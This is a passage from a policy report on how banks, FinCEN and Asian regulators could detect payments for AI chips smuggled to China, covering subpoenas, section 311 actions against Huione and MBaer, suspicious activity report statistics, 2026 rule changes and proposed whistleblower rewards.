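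The Treasury and the Justice Department can also subpoena records from a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. Since 2021 they have been able to ask for records held abroad that have nothing to do with that account. If the foreign bank neither complies nor challenges the subpoena in court, they can order the US bank that holds the account to close it within ten business days.

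In 2019 a US appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean payments. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the Chinese government.

Investigators could use a subpoena to find out who funded the Southeast Asian buyer in the New York case, but they must first know which bank to ask. Subpoenas therefore help them reconstruct a purchase they already suspect, but do little to uncover new ones.

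### Cutting off a foreign institution

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury, acting through FinCEN, declare a foreign financial institution to be "of primary money laundering concern". FinCEN can then order US banks to keep extra records or file extra reports on the institution, or forbid them from holding correspondent accounts for it.

FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) applied the ban to Huione, a Cambodian group that ran a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace where merchants sold services to scammers. According to Mondaq, FinCEN found that Huione laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. Some of that money came from North Korean hackers.

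FinCEN proposed the ban on Huione in May 2025 and issued the final rule on 16 October. The rule took effect on 17 November. US banks may not hold accounts for Huione, and they must take steps to stop other foreign banks from using their US accounts for Huione's transactions. Without the second requirement, Huione could have kept using dollars through any foreign bank that still had an account at a US bank.

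Huione Group seems to have continued under another name. Cambodia licensed H-Pay in June 2025, the month after FinCEN's proposal. By November, H-Pay signs had replaced those of Huione's payment company at its headquarters and several branches, and a Huione hotline had told a journalist to use H-Pay's app. These details come from FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026), a June proposal to extend the ban to H-Pay and any other successor. Like a front company, Huione could easily change its name, but the new name did not restore customers' confidence, and they staged a run on H-Pay in December 2025.

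The power can work faster when the local regulator is already acting. On 26 February 2026 FinCEN proposed to cut off MBaer Merchant Bank, a small Swiss bank it accused of handling money for sanctioned Russian and Iranian interests. A day later the Swiss regulator announced that it had withdrawn the bank's licence. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN's 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer And High-Risk Financial Crime*, the Swiss regulator had begun its own investigation in 2024 and found that 98 percent of the assets the bank took in came from high-risk clients.

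An ordinary bank in Singapore or Malaysia that held one front company's account would be a very different target from Huione. Before imposing a ban, FinCEN must consider how much lawful business the institution does and whether cutting it off would harm the payment system. Those factors favoured action against Huione but would weigh heavily against cutting off a large commercial bank. FinCEN could more plausibly use the power against a small bank that repeatedly served chip smugglers.

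### Singapore's position

Singapore does not enforce US controls on AI chips because they are unilateral, and its own law on strategic goods follows lists agreed by many countries. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but expected companies to take them into account. This position partly explains why Singapore's chip prosecution is for fraud.

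Singapore can adopt such controls. In 2022 it imposed its own export controls and financial measures on Russia, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Further details on measures and guidance regarding Singapore unilateral sanctions on Russia* describes. It has not done the same for AI chips bound for China.

Singapore's government addressed its main written advice about chips to traders and the agents who file customs declarations, not to banks. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued with the trade ministry that April, encouraged traders and agents to identify their customers, screen end users and watch for odd shipping routes.

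Banks in Singapore answer to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), whose most relevant guidance is an August 2023 circular on sanctions. In it, MAS expects banks to keep up with other countries' unilateral sanctions that could affect their business, according to Mondaq's *MAS Publishes Circular On Ensuring Effective Detection Of Sanctions-Related Risks*. After an event such as a new sanctions listing, MAS recommends a lookback, in which a bank searches past transfers for customers who dealt with the listed party. MAS also recommends software that looks for links between customers and sanctioned parties, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Circular Sets out Additional Guidance to FIs on Measures to Detect* (2023).

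A lookback would also suit export controls, though the circular does not require one for them. On 23 November 2026 the United States moved to add Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. A bank in Singapore could now search its records for customers that paid those companies or received money from them. Some will be landlords and electricity suppliers, but others might be companies that funded purchases.

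Singapore's government has offered Washington more help since the November rule. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it can help the United States check chips inside Singapore and is discussing a way for the United States to do its own enforcement. He also said that Singapore had asked the United States for information about Megaspeed's purchases and that "not all of it was forthcoming".

Most of the chips billed through Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore may have no customs record of chips that never enter, so a Singapore company's bank records may be the best local evidence of who paid for them.

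### Lenders that asked anyway

The November rule places no duty on banks as such, but banks in Singapore reacted within days. Citigroup, Standard Chartered, DBS, OCBC and UOB began reviewing their data-centre clients across Southeast Asia. *Banks press Southeast Asia data center clients on US chip curbs*, published in The Standard and citing Bloomberg, reports that they are asking clients to say who uses the chips and to prove that they comply with the US rules. Their main concern is "neoclouds", companies that buy many chips and rent out the computing power. Some of the banks are updating MAS on their progress. MAS said only that it expects financial institutions to remain vigilant and assess their risks.

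Lenders have their own reason to ask whether a data centre complies with export controls. One that breaks them may lose its supply of chips or its customers, and then be unable to repay its loan. DBS says its standard terms include assurances that borrowers comply with applicable domestic and international laws. Depending on its wording, such a clause can let a Singapore bank hold a borrower by contract to a US rule that Singapore itself does not enforce.

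Maybank, Malaysia's largest bank, is also reviewing its portfolio. Lenders have frozen work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии из-за новых ограничений США*, which cites Bloomberg.

These checks will cover companies that borrow. But the front company in the invented order paid with money other companies had sent it and did not need a loan, so it would have had an ordinary account, and no credit officer would have asked where the servers would run.

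### Hong Kong, Malaysia and Taiwan

Hong Kong enforces United Nations sanctions but not the unilateral sanctions of other countries. Its banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), told banks in August 2020 that such sanctions had no legal status there.

Banks in Hong Kong nevertheless have detailed guidance on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. It is in an appendix to the Hong Kong Association of Banks' *Frequently Asked Questions in relation to Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Financing of Terrorism* (2024), which the HKMA published that December. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons wrote in *New Guidance for Hong Kong Banks on Dual-use Goods* that the guidance was the most detailed of its kind for banks that it knew of anywhere. The document is not law, but the HKMA expects banks to follow it or record why they do something else.

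The guidance asks banks to find out how much a customer trades in dual-use goods and whether those goods are used for money laundering, weapons proliferation or sanctioned activities. A Hong Kong bank that follows it might learn that a kitchenware wholesaler has started buying AI servers. But Hong Kong does not enforce the US licence requirement, so this would not by itself show a crime under local law. HKMA's *Thematic Review of Sanctions Screening Systems* (2026), another circular sent to all banks in March 2026, is also about sanctions.

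Malaysia has gone further than Singapore or Hong Kong in adopting the US concern as its own. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, and exporters must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. Sending the 40 servers in the invented order from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong without a permit would therefore break Malaysian law as well. The front company's bank could then suspect a local offence, which is a much clearer basis for a report to the Malaysian authorities. The permit rule applies to exporters, and it is unclear whether Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, has given banks any advice of its own about chips.

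Taiwan has its own export controls and in June 2025 added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted parties. Its prosecutors have brought a criminal case over AI servers sent to China, so a Taiwanese bank also has domestic law to consider.

### What happened when Washington threatened banks over Russia

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury sanction foreign banks for handling significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. It also covered the sale to Russia of certain goods, such as machine tools and materials for making semiconductors. The Treasury could freeze a bank's US assets or restrict its correspondent accounts. The order applied to transactions in any currency and, unlike General Prohibition 10, did not require the bank to have known what the payment was for.

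In June 2024 the Treasury widened the threat to foreign banks by redefining Russia's military industry to include everyone it had sanctioned under its main Russia programme, including the country's largest banks. A foreign bank could now be at risk even if a payment was for harmless goods.

Banks reacted before the Treasury had sanctioned many of them. Press reports in early 2024 described banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates delaying or returning payments from Russia, asking for more documents and closing accounts. Chinese exports to Russia were about 16 percent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data, and Turkish exports fell by about a third in the first quarter. Other causes probably contributed, but Russia's central bank also blamed payment difficulties for weaker imports.

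Traders adapted within months. Some moved to small Chinese regional banks with little dollar business to lose. Others paid through agents in third countries, who charged a commission, or settled debts by offsetting exports against imports. The A7 network emerged to sell a similar service. Chinese exports to Russia were about 4 percent higher in 2024 as a whole than in 2023.

That total includes cars, telephones and many other goods that no US rule banned, so it doesn't measure how many weapons parts got through. It does show that banks' refusals delayed trade and made it more expensive without stopping it for long. The threat worked best on large banks, which had the most to lose, and pushed business towards banks with little to lose.

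### Extending the threat to AI chips

Foreign banks appear to face no comparable threat over AI chips. The November rule requires licences for shipping chips and for supplying computing power, according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). The listing of Megaspeed restricts what exporters may send it. Neither measure provides for cutting off a foreign bank's dollar accounts, but the general powers described above still apply to a foreign bank that handles a chip payment.

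Supporters of a new threat could argue that it would give a front company's own bank a reason to ask where the money came from. General Prohibition 10 gives the bank little reason to ask while BIS brings no cases. Large banks in Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong need dollars at least as much as the Chinese banks that pulled back from Russia.

The Russian precedent fits chips badly in one respect. A Chinese bank could protect itself by refusing Russian customers, who were a small part of its business and whom it could recognise by name and address. To protect itself over chips, a bank would have to refuse server buyers in Malaysia, or Chinese technology companies, many of which buy chips lawfully. If banks could be penalised without knowing that a payment broke the rules, their caution would mainly affect those customers.

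Some of that caution has already appeared. Analysts expect Singapore banks to lend less to data centres because of the November rule, according to The Business Times' *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing*. Borrowers with American cloud companies as tenants will probably cope, but a young firm that rents computing power to customers the bank does not know may not, even if it is lawful. Shipments to Singapore are also stalling while suppliers work out what the rule requires, according to the same newspaper's *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*.

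A second objection is that banks could face contradictory laws. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese companies to sue those who help carry out foreign measures against them. KWM notes that some institutions fear that obeying one country's sanctions will breach another's rules. A Hong Kong bank with most of its customers on the mainland does face this risk. When the European Union sanctioned two small Chinese banks over Russia in July 2025, China responded the next month by barring its companies and citizens from dealing with two Lithuanian banks.

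The third concern is that banks and their customers would use the dollar less. American dealers would still want dollars, so the last payment in a chip purchase would probably still pass through New York. But the hidden buyer can send money to the front in yuan through China's own payment system, and a US correspondent bank would never see that transfer. If a threat pushed more of these transfers into yuan, the evidence of who funded the front would be with the front's bank and the sender's bank, both outside FinCEN's reach.

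## What has bank reporting uncovered, and what would uncover more?

American banks report suspected export-control evasion to FinCEN, which has published one detailed analysis of their reports, focused on Russia. The only figures covering AI chips are a few totals from FinCEN and BIS that combine chips with every other controlled product.

### Almost $1 billion in 333 reports

In September 2023, FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* identified 333 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that contained the key term from the two Russia alerts and were filed between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023. They described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million per report. Banks and similar institutions filed 96 percent of them.

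The reports named 1,795 people and companies. Of these, 976 had addresses in the United States, 322 in Russia, 130 in mainland China and 126 in Hong Kong. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Cyprus each had fewer than 50. Many of the American companies made or sold electronics, and some may not have known where their goods were going. Most of the companies that FinCEN linked to possible evasion were in electronics, and a smaller group were in industrial machinery.

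In most cases the payment details did not show exactly what the buyer had bought. Banks worked out the trade from what they knew about the customer, from invoices and bills of lading, and from their own research. One American maker of fluid-handling parts received wires from Russia until October 2022, and then from a company in Central Asia. Its bank could notice this from the customer's account alone. A server dealer's bank could look for the same pattern around October 2022, when the chip controls began, by checking whether Chinese payers stopped and a new Malaysian payer began sending similar amounts.

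FinCEN says the $1 billion includes attempted payments, payments that were never made, and reports that continue or amend earlier ones, so it is not an estimate of evasion. The transactions date back to April 2016, almost six years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so some probably broke no rule at the time.

Such a total can be far from the real amount, as the invented order of 40 servers shows. If the dealer's bank and a New York correspondent each reported the $12 million, and one of them later amended its report, adding the reports would give $36 million. If neither bank noticed anything, the total would be zero, even though the servers had gone to Hong Kong. The trade lawyer Anthony Rapa noted in Global Trade Review's *Banks report US$1bn of suspected Russian export control evasion* that the US$1bn figure covers only what banks detected.

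The analysis also covers only reports that include the key term, so it would exclude a bank's report that described a suspicious electronics payment but left out the term.

### What BIS did with the reports

When the analysis came out, FinCEN quoted BIS's Matthew Axelrod as saying the bureau had used the reports to start investigations and add companies to the Entity List. He gave no numbers at the time.

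By December 2024, according to Axelrod (2024), *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, BIS analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 SARs containing either the Russian or the global key term. They had acted on more than 160 of them, about 11 percent, by sending agents a new lead, advancing an existing case or preparing an Entity List proposal.

One useful report in nine is a decent yield, but a lead sent to an agent may come to nothing, and BIS did not say how many of the 160 led to a seizure, a charge or a listing. In the same speech, Axelrod said his team's nominations had added over 900 parties to the Entity List in three years, but he did not attribute that total to bank reports. BIS does not appear to have published a newer figure on its use of SARs.

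BIS had about 40 analysts, enough to read the reports. Fourteen hundred in about two and a half years is fewer than 50 a month. Following them up is harder, because BIS had about 150 agents for a country that made more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021.

Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* reported that BIS expected the global key term, introduced in November 2023, to bring in leads on advanced semiconductors, among other things. By the end of September 2024, banks had used it in about 250 reports, according to FinCEN's review of that fiscal year. That is about one in 19,000 of the 4.7 million SARs filed in the year. The review gives similar counts for other key terms introduced during the year. The monthly rates below are calculated from each publication date to 30 September 2024.

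| Subject of the key term | Published | Reports in fiscal 2024 | Reports per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic tax credit fraud | 22 November 2023 | 1,250 | 121 |
| Counterfeit US passport cards | 15 April 2024 | 210 | 38 |
| Timeshare fraud | 16 July 2024 | 90 | 36 |
| Financing of Hamas | 20 October 2023 | 320 | 28 |
| Global export-control evasion | 6 November 2023 | 250 | 23 |
| Fentanyl supply | 20 June 2024 | 70 | 21 |
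| Iran-backed terrorist groups | 8 May 2024 | 30 | 6 |

The three most reported subjects are all frauds. A bank often learns of a fraud because a customer reports losing money or the bank loses money itself, but when a front company's chip purchase goes smoothly, nobody complains to the bank.

The 250 reports cover every controlled product and every destination except Russia's war effort. The number about AI chips is unpublished and could be a few dozen. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs, but its list of that year's alerts no longer shows how many reports each alert prompted.

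### Why the chip cases don't mention SARs

A bank may not reveal that a SAR exists, and officials who receive one face similar limits. Investigators use the SAR as a lead and subpoena the account records, which the court papers then cite instead. Readers therefore can't tell from the Florida indictment whether a bank reported the wires from China in 2023 or an agent found them after a tip about the chips.

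Other sources of detection are easier to see. In the Georgia case, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off investigators. An anonymous tip led to the Singapore arrests, according to *Issue Brief*, a paper by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The same paper describes how Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. This was discovered when an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work.

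These accounts may understate how useful banks were, because a bank's part in a case would stay secret. But agencies can publish totals without exposing any single report. IRS Criminal Investigation, for example, reported that 11.7 percent of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and about nine in ten of those filings were SARs. BIS could publish a similar percentage for chip investigations, which would answer much of the question of what bank reporting has uncovered.

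### Too many reports, too little feedback

Critics have long said that banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) defensively. A bank that fails to report can face a large fine, as Bank of America did in October, while an unnecessary report takes only staff time. The number of SARs rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. JD Supra described a reform movement that doubted the reports' value to investigators and objected to their growing cost to banks.

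The complaint about feedback is that banks rarely learn whether their reports were useful, so they can't adjust what they look for. Blanco, a former director of FinCEN, accepted part of this. He listed better feedback among the agency's aims and said that measuring the value of bank reporting "is not an easy task."

FinCEN says investigators use the reports heavily. They searched the data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and 91 percent of survey respondents who search it called it valuable. About 1,400 people answered the survey, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. People who find the data valuable were probably more likely to reply.

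FinCEN cites its published analyses and FinCEN Exchange, a series of meetings with banks and investigators, as sources of feedback for banks. FinCEN says one meeting, on 16 November 2023, brought BIS together with small and mid-sized institutions to discuss Russian evasion. Such meetings can teach banks about a pattern, but they don't tell a bank whether a particular report it filed was right.

The count of 250 suggests a shortage of recognised export-control cases more than an excess of reports. Both complaints can still be true, because a report filed out of caution, with only the description "unusual wires from Asia", may concern smuggled servers without anyone knowing it.

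### What changed in 2026

US agencies made or proposed several changes this year that affect what banks and investigators can find. None of them was about chips.

On 11 August FinCEN permanently ended the duty of US companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The Corporate Transparency Act had created the duty to expose anonymous companies. The U.S. Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the change relieves millions of law-abiding owners of a burden "without compromising our national security". FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans had already filed. Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* explains that the Treasury relies on a clause that lets the Secretary exempt companies. *FinCEN Finalizes Changes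 to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Butler Snow, says the matter may not be settled.

A register of owners would have helped less than it seems in four of the six US chip cases, which involved American companies. Investigators knew who ran Janford, ALX, Hao Global and Earthmade, and the hidden buyers in China would not have appeared as owners if they held no shares and had no control. The register would have been more useful in the Gatekeeper investigation, where people at the Colorado company's address had not heard of it. An agent could have looked up who owned the company, or found that it had filed nothing, which would itself have been an offence.

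Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. A Malaysian front company that only buys from an American dealer is not registered, so it never had to report.

The second change would affect how regulators supervise banks. In April, FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July. Banks would have to include FinCEN's list of national priorities in their risk assessments. Supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

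FinCEN says the rule would let banks move staff from low risks to high ones and stop examiners from replacing a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in December 2025 that she wanted to help law enforcement while reducing a burden that falls disproportionately on community banks (quoted in slides from Gibson Dunn, 2026).

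The proposal could make banks better or worse at detecting illicit chip payments. A bank that stopped writing up thousands of doubtful cash deposits would have time to ask a reseller which customer had ordered its servers. But the bank would also have less to fear from missing a front company, because one miss would look like an isolated failure even if the company had moved $50 million. Much depends on which priorities supervisors use to judge banks. The list that FinCEN published in June 2021 includes the financing of weapons proliferation but does not name export-control evasion. If supervisors use that list, a bank could neglect chip payments and still comply with the rule.

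On 6 November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 plan to lower the threshold for recording and passing on the details of cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. Payments for controlled servers are far above both thresholds. FinCEN had argued that criminals were using smaller payments, while Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, had called the plan "warrantless financial surveillance". According to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026), the agencies withdrew it because more than five years had passed, the cryptocurrency industry had changed, and they wanted new public comments.

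A less noticed withdrawal a month earlier was more relevant to chip payments. Another plan from 2020 would have required US banks and money services businesses to identify the other party when a customer dealt with a self-hosted wallet, which its owner controls without an exchange or other company. It would also have required them to report such transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN. According to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026), FinCEN said the withdrawal was part of making digital-asset rules "fit-for-purpose", and Coin Center had objected that the plan set a double standard for cryptocurrency.

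If a broker in Shenzhen had sent $3 million in stablecoins from his own wallet to a US exchange, the plan would have required the exchange to ask who he was, but his answer might have been false. The duty could also have fallen on the wrong firm. For example, Evita Pay, the licensed Florida company in the Gugnin case, would have had to report on its own customers.

In a joint statement on 2 September, the regulators told banks that they must keep a SAR secret but may discuss the underlying transactions with the customer and ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. The statement did not change the law, but it could help because some banks may have avoided asking for fear of revealing a SAR.

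### A chip alert, a key term and a customs code

The quickest change would be for FinCEN to issue an alert on AI chips with its own key term. The idea seems to have no prominent backer, perhaps because it doesn't require legislation.

A key term alone would only sort the reports that banks already file. To prompt new reports, the alert would have to describe what happened in the chip cases, where a property company bought electronics, a dormant firm received $50 million, and shipping companies paid for servers. It could also suggest that banks ask server buyers who supplied the money and where the machines will run, since a bank needs no technical knowledge to ask either question.

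Banks might respond to the alert by reporting every Malaysian data centre. FinCEN could limit this by describing innocent cases, such as a treasury company that pays for its whole group, alongside suspicious ones. After a year, it could compare the number of reports with the number that BIS acted on, and withdraw or rewrite the alert if BIS had acted on too few.

New customs codes would take much longer. The worldwide codes change only every few years, by agreement among many governments. The United States could add its own code for AI servers, but BIS would learn little from it, since American exporters must already declare the BIS classification of a controlled item when they file export data. The information is missing further along the route, for example between Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong, so Malaysia and Hong Kong would have to adopt the code too.

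Even if AI servers had their own customs code, someone could still declare them as "computer parts". A specific code would make the false declaration more obvious and easier to prosecute, and it would let customs agencies count AI servers entering and leaving a country. Banks would benefit only when they held a customs document, so this is probably the weakest of the ideas here for banks, though it could help investigators.

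### Connecting orders to payments

In the invented order, the dealer knew that a Hong Kong trader had paid for a Malaysian company's servers. The dealer's bank saw the payment but not the order. If dealers gave their banks the buyer's name for each large sale, software could compare it with the payer's name, and the bank would ask a short question about any mismatch.

No bill this year appears to propose that. The nearest is the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to give the Commerce Department credible information about possible diversion, and would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsor it in the House. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators had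 not decided whether to keep it in the final text, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Under that bill the information would go to the government, and banks would receive it only if BIS chose to share it. Location checks could still uncover more than any change to banking. If a server sold to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur turned out to be in Shenzhen, investigators would have a specific sale to start from, and bank records would then show who paid.

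Dealers would object to sending banks order data that includes their customers' names and prices, and a dealer that was part of the scheme would send false data. Dealers already have both the order and the payment details, so BIS could get most of the benefit by adding one sentence to its guidance for chip sellers, asking them to find out why anyone other than the buyer is paying.

### Sharing between banks

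US banks that voluntarily register with FinCEN can already share information about suspected money laundering with one another under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. More than 7,200 institutions had registered in fiscal 2025. Over 65,480 SARs mentioned such sharing that year, up from 48,223 the year before but still only about 1.4 percent of all SARs. FinCEN encourages every institution to join, arguing that sharing can reveal networks no single bank could detect.

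Information sharing between banks would be most useful in the cases with American front companies. Hao Global's bank saw the foreign money arrive, while its supplier's bank saw only domestic payments. If either bank had called the other, the two could have worked out that foreign money was buying the hardware. US money-laundering law covers smuggling, so the subject should not prevent banks from sharing this information.

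One of the banks still has to be suspicious enough to call. Wider sharing can also harm honest customers, because a start-up that one bank distrusts could become distrusted by several without learning why.

The front company in the invented order used a Malaysian bank, which section 314(b) does not cover. FinCEN can request information from its foreign counterparts through the Egmont Group, a network of 182 national agencies that receive banks' reports. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 539 requests, for all crimes and all countries, and received 888 reports that its counterparts volunteered. FinCEN could receive a Malaysian report about a server buyer this way if the Malaysian authorities thought it worth sending.

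Under section 314(a), investigators who already have a suspect's name can ask FinCEN to send it to banks across the country, which must search their records. The suspicion must concern money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 suspects, and banks found 64,259 matches. An agent who learned of one front company in Texas could use a request to find out whether it held accounts at any other bank, but would first need to get the company's name from another source.

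### Paying informants

An employee of a front company, or an accounts clerk who notices who paid an invoice, may know things that banks cannot see. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to report what they know. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026. According to Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days if it found a report credible, and the fines would fund the programme.

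For a fine the size of Applied Materials' $252 million, the reward would be about $25 million to $76 million, which might well persuade someone to risk their career.

IAPS supports the bill. Some critics fear that people would stage violations to claim rewards, but IAPS replies that the money comes only from penalties on the wrongdoer. Others point out that BIS already has more leads than it can follow. IAPS replies that insiders bring better evidence, and that BIS's funding rose by 23 percent for fiscal 2026. When earlier reward schemes began, people also worried that employees might exaggerate, or report to the authorities instead of to their employer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose reward scheme is the model for the bill, makes informants swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports.

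The hardest objection to the bill is that some violators couldn't pay. IAPS concedes that BIS would struggle to collect from a small reseller in Singapore or Malaysia, and informants would then get nothing. BIS would have the same problem with American fronts such as Hao Global, which prosecutors said had almost no assets. The bill would work better against large distributors and server makers. IAPS also found that, as the bill then stood, the fund could receive only civil penalties from BIS, not criminal fines, and the US chip-smuggling cases so far are criminal prosecutions.

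FinCEN has its own reward scheme for tips on money laundering and sanctions, and proposed detailed rules for it in April. Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program* (2026) notes that the proposed rules leave out violations of Commerce's export controls, though FinCEN could pass a tip to BIS, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A clerk who reported the Hong Kong trader could therefore be rewarded only if the case also led to Treasury or Justice Department action over laundering or sanctions.

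The House version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act came out of committee on 22 April, according to the online tracker Congress Docket (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). In November, The Korea Times did not include it among the three chip bills it listed as part of the Senate's defence bill. If the House does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
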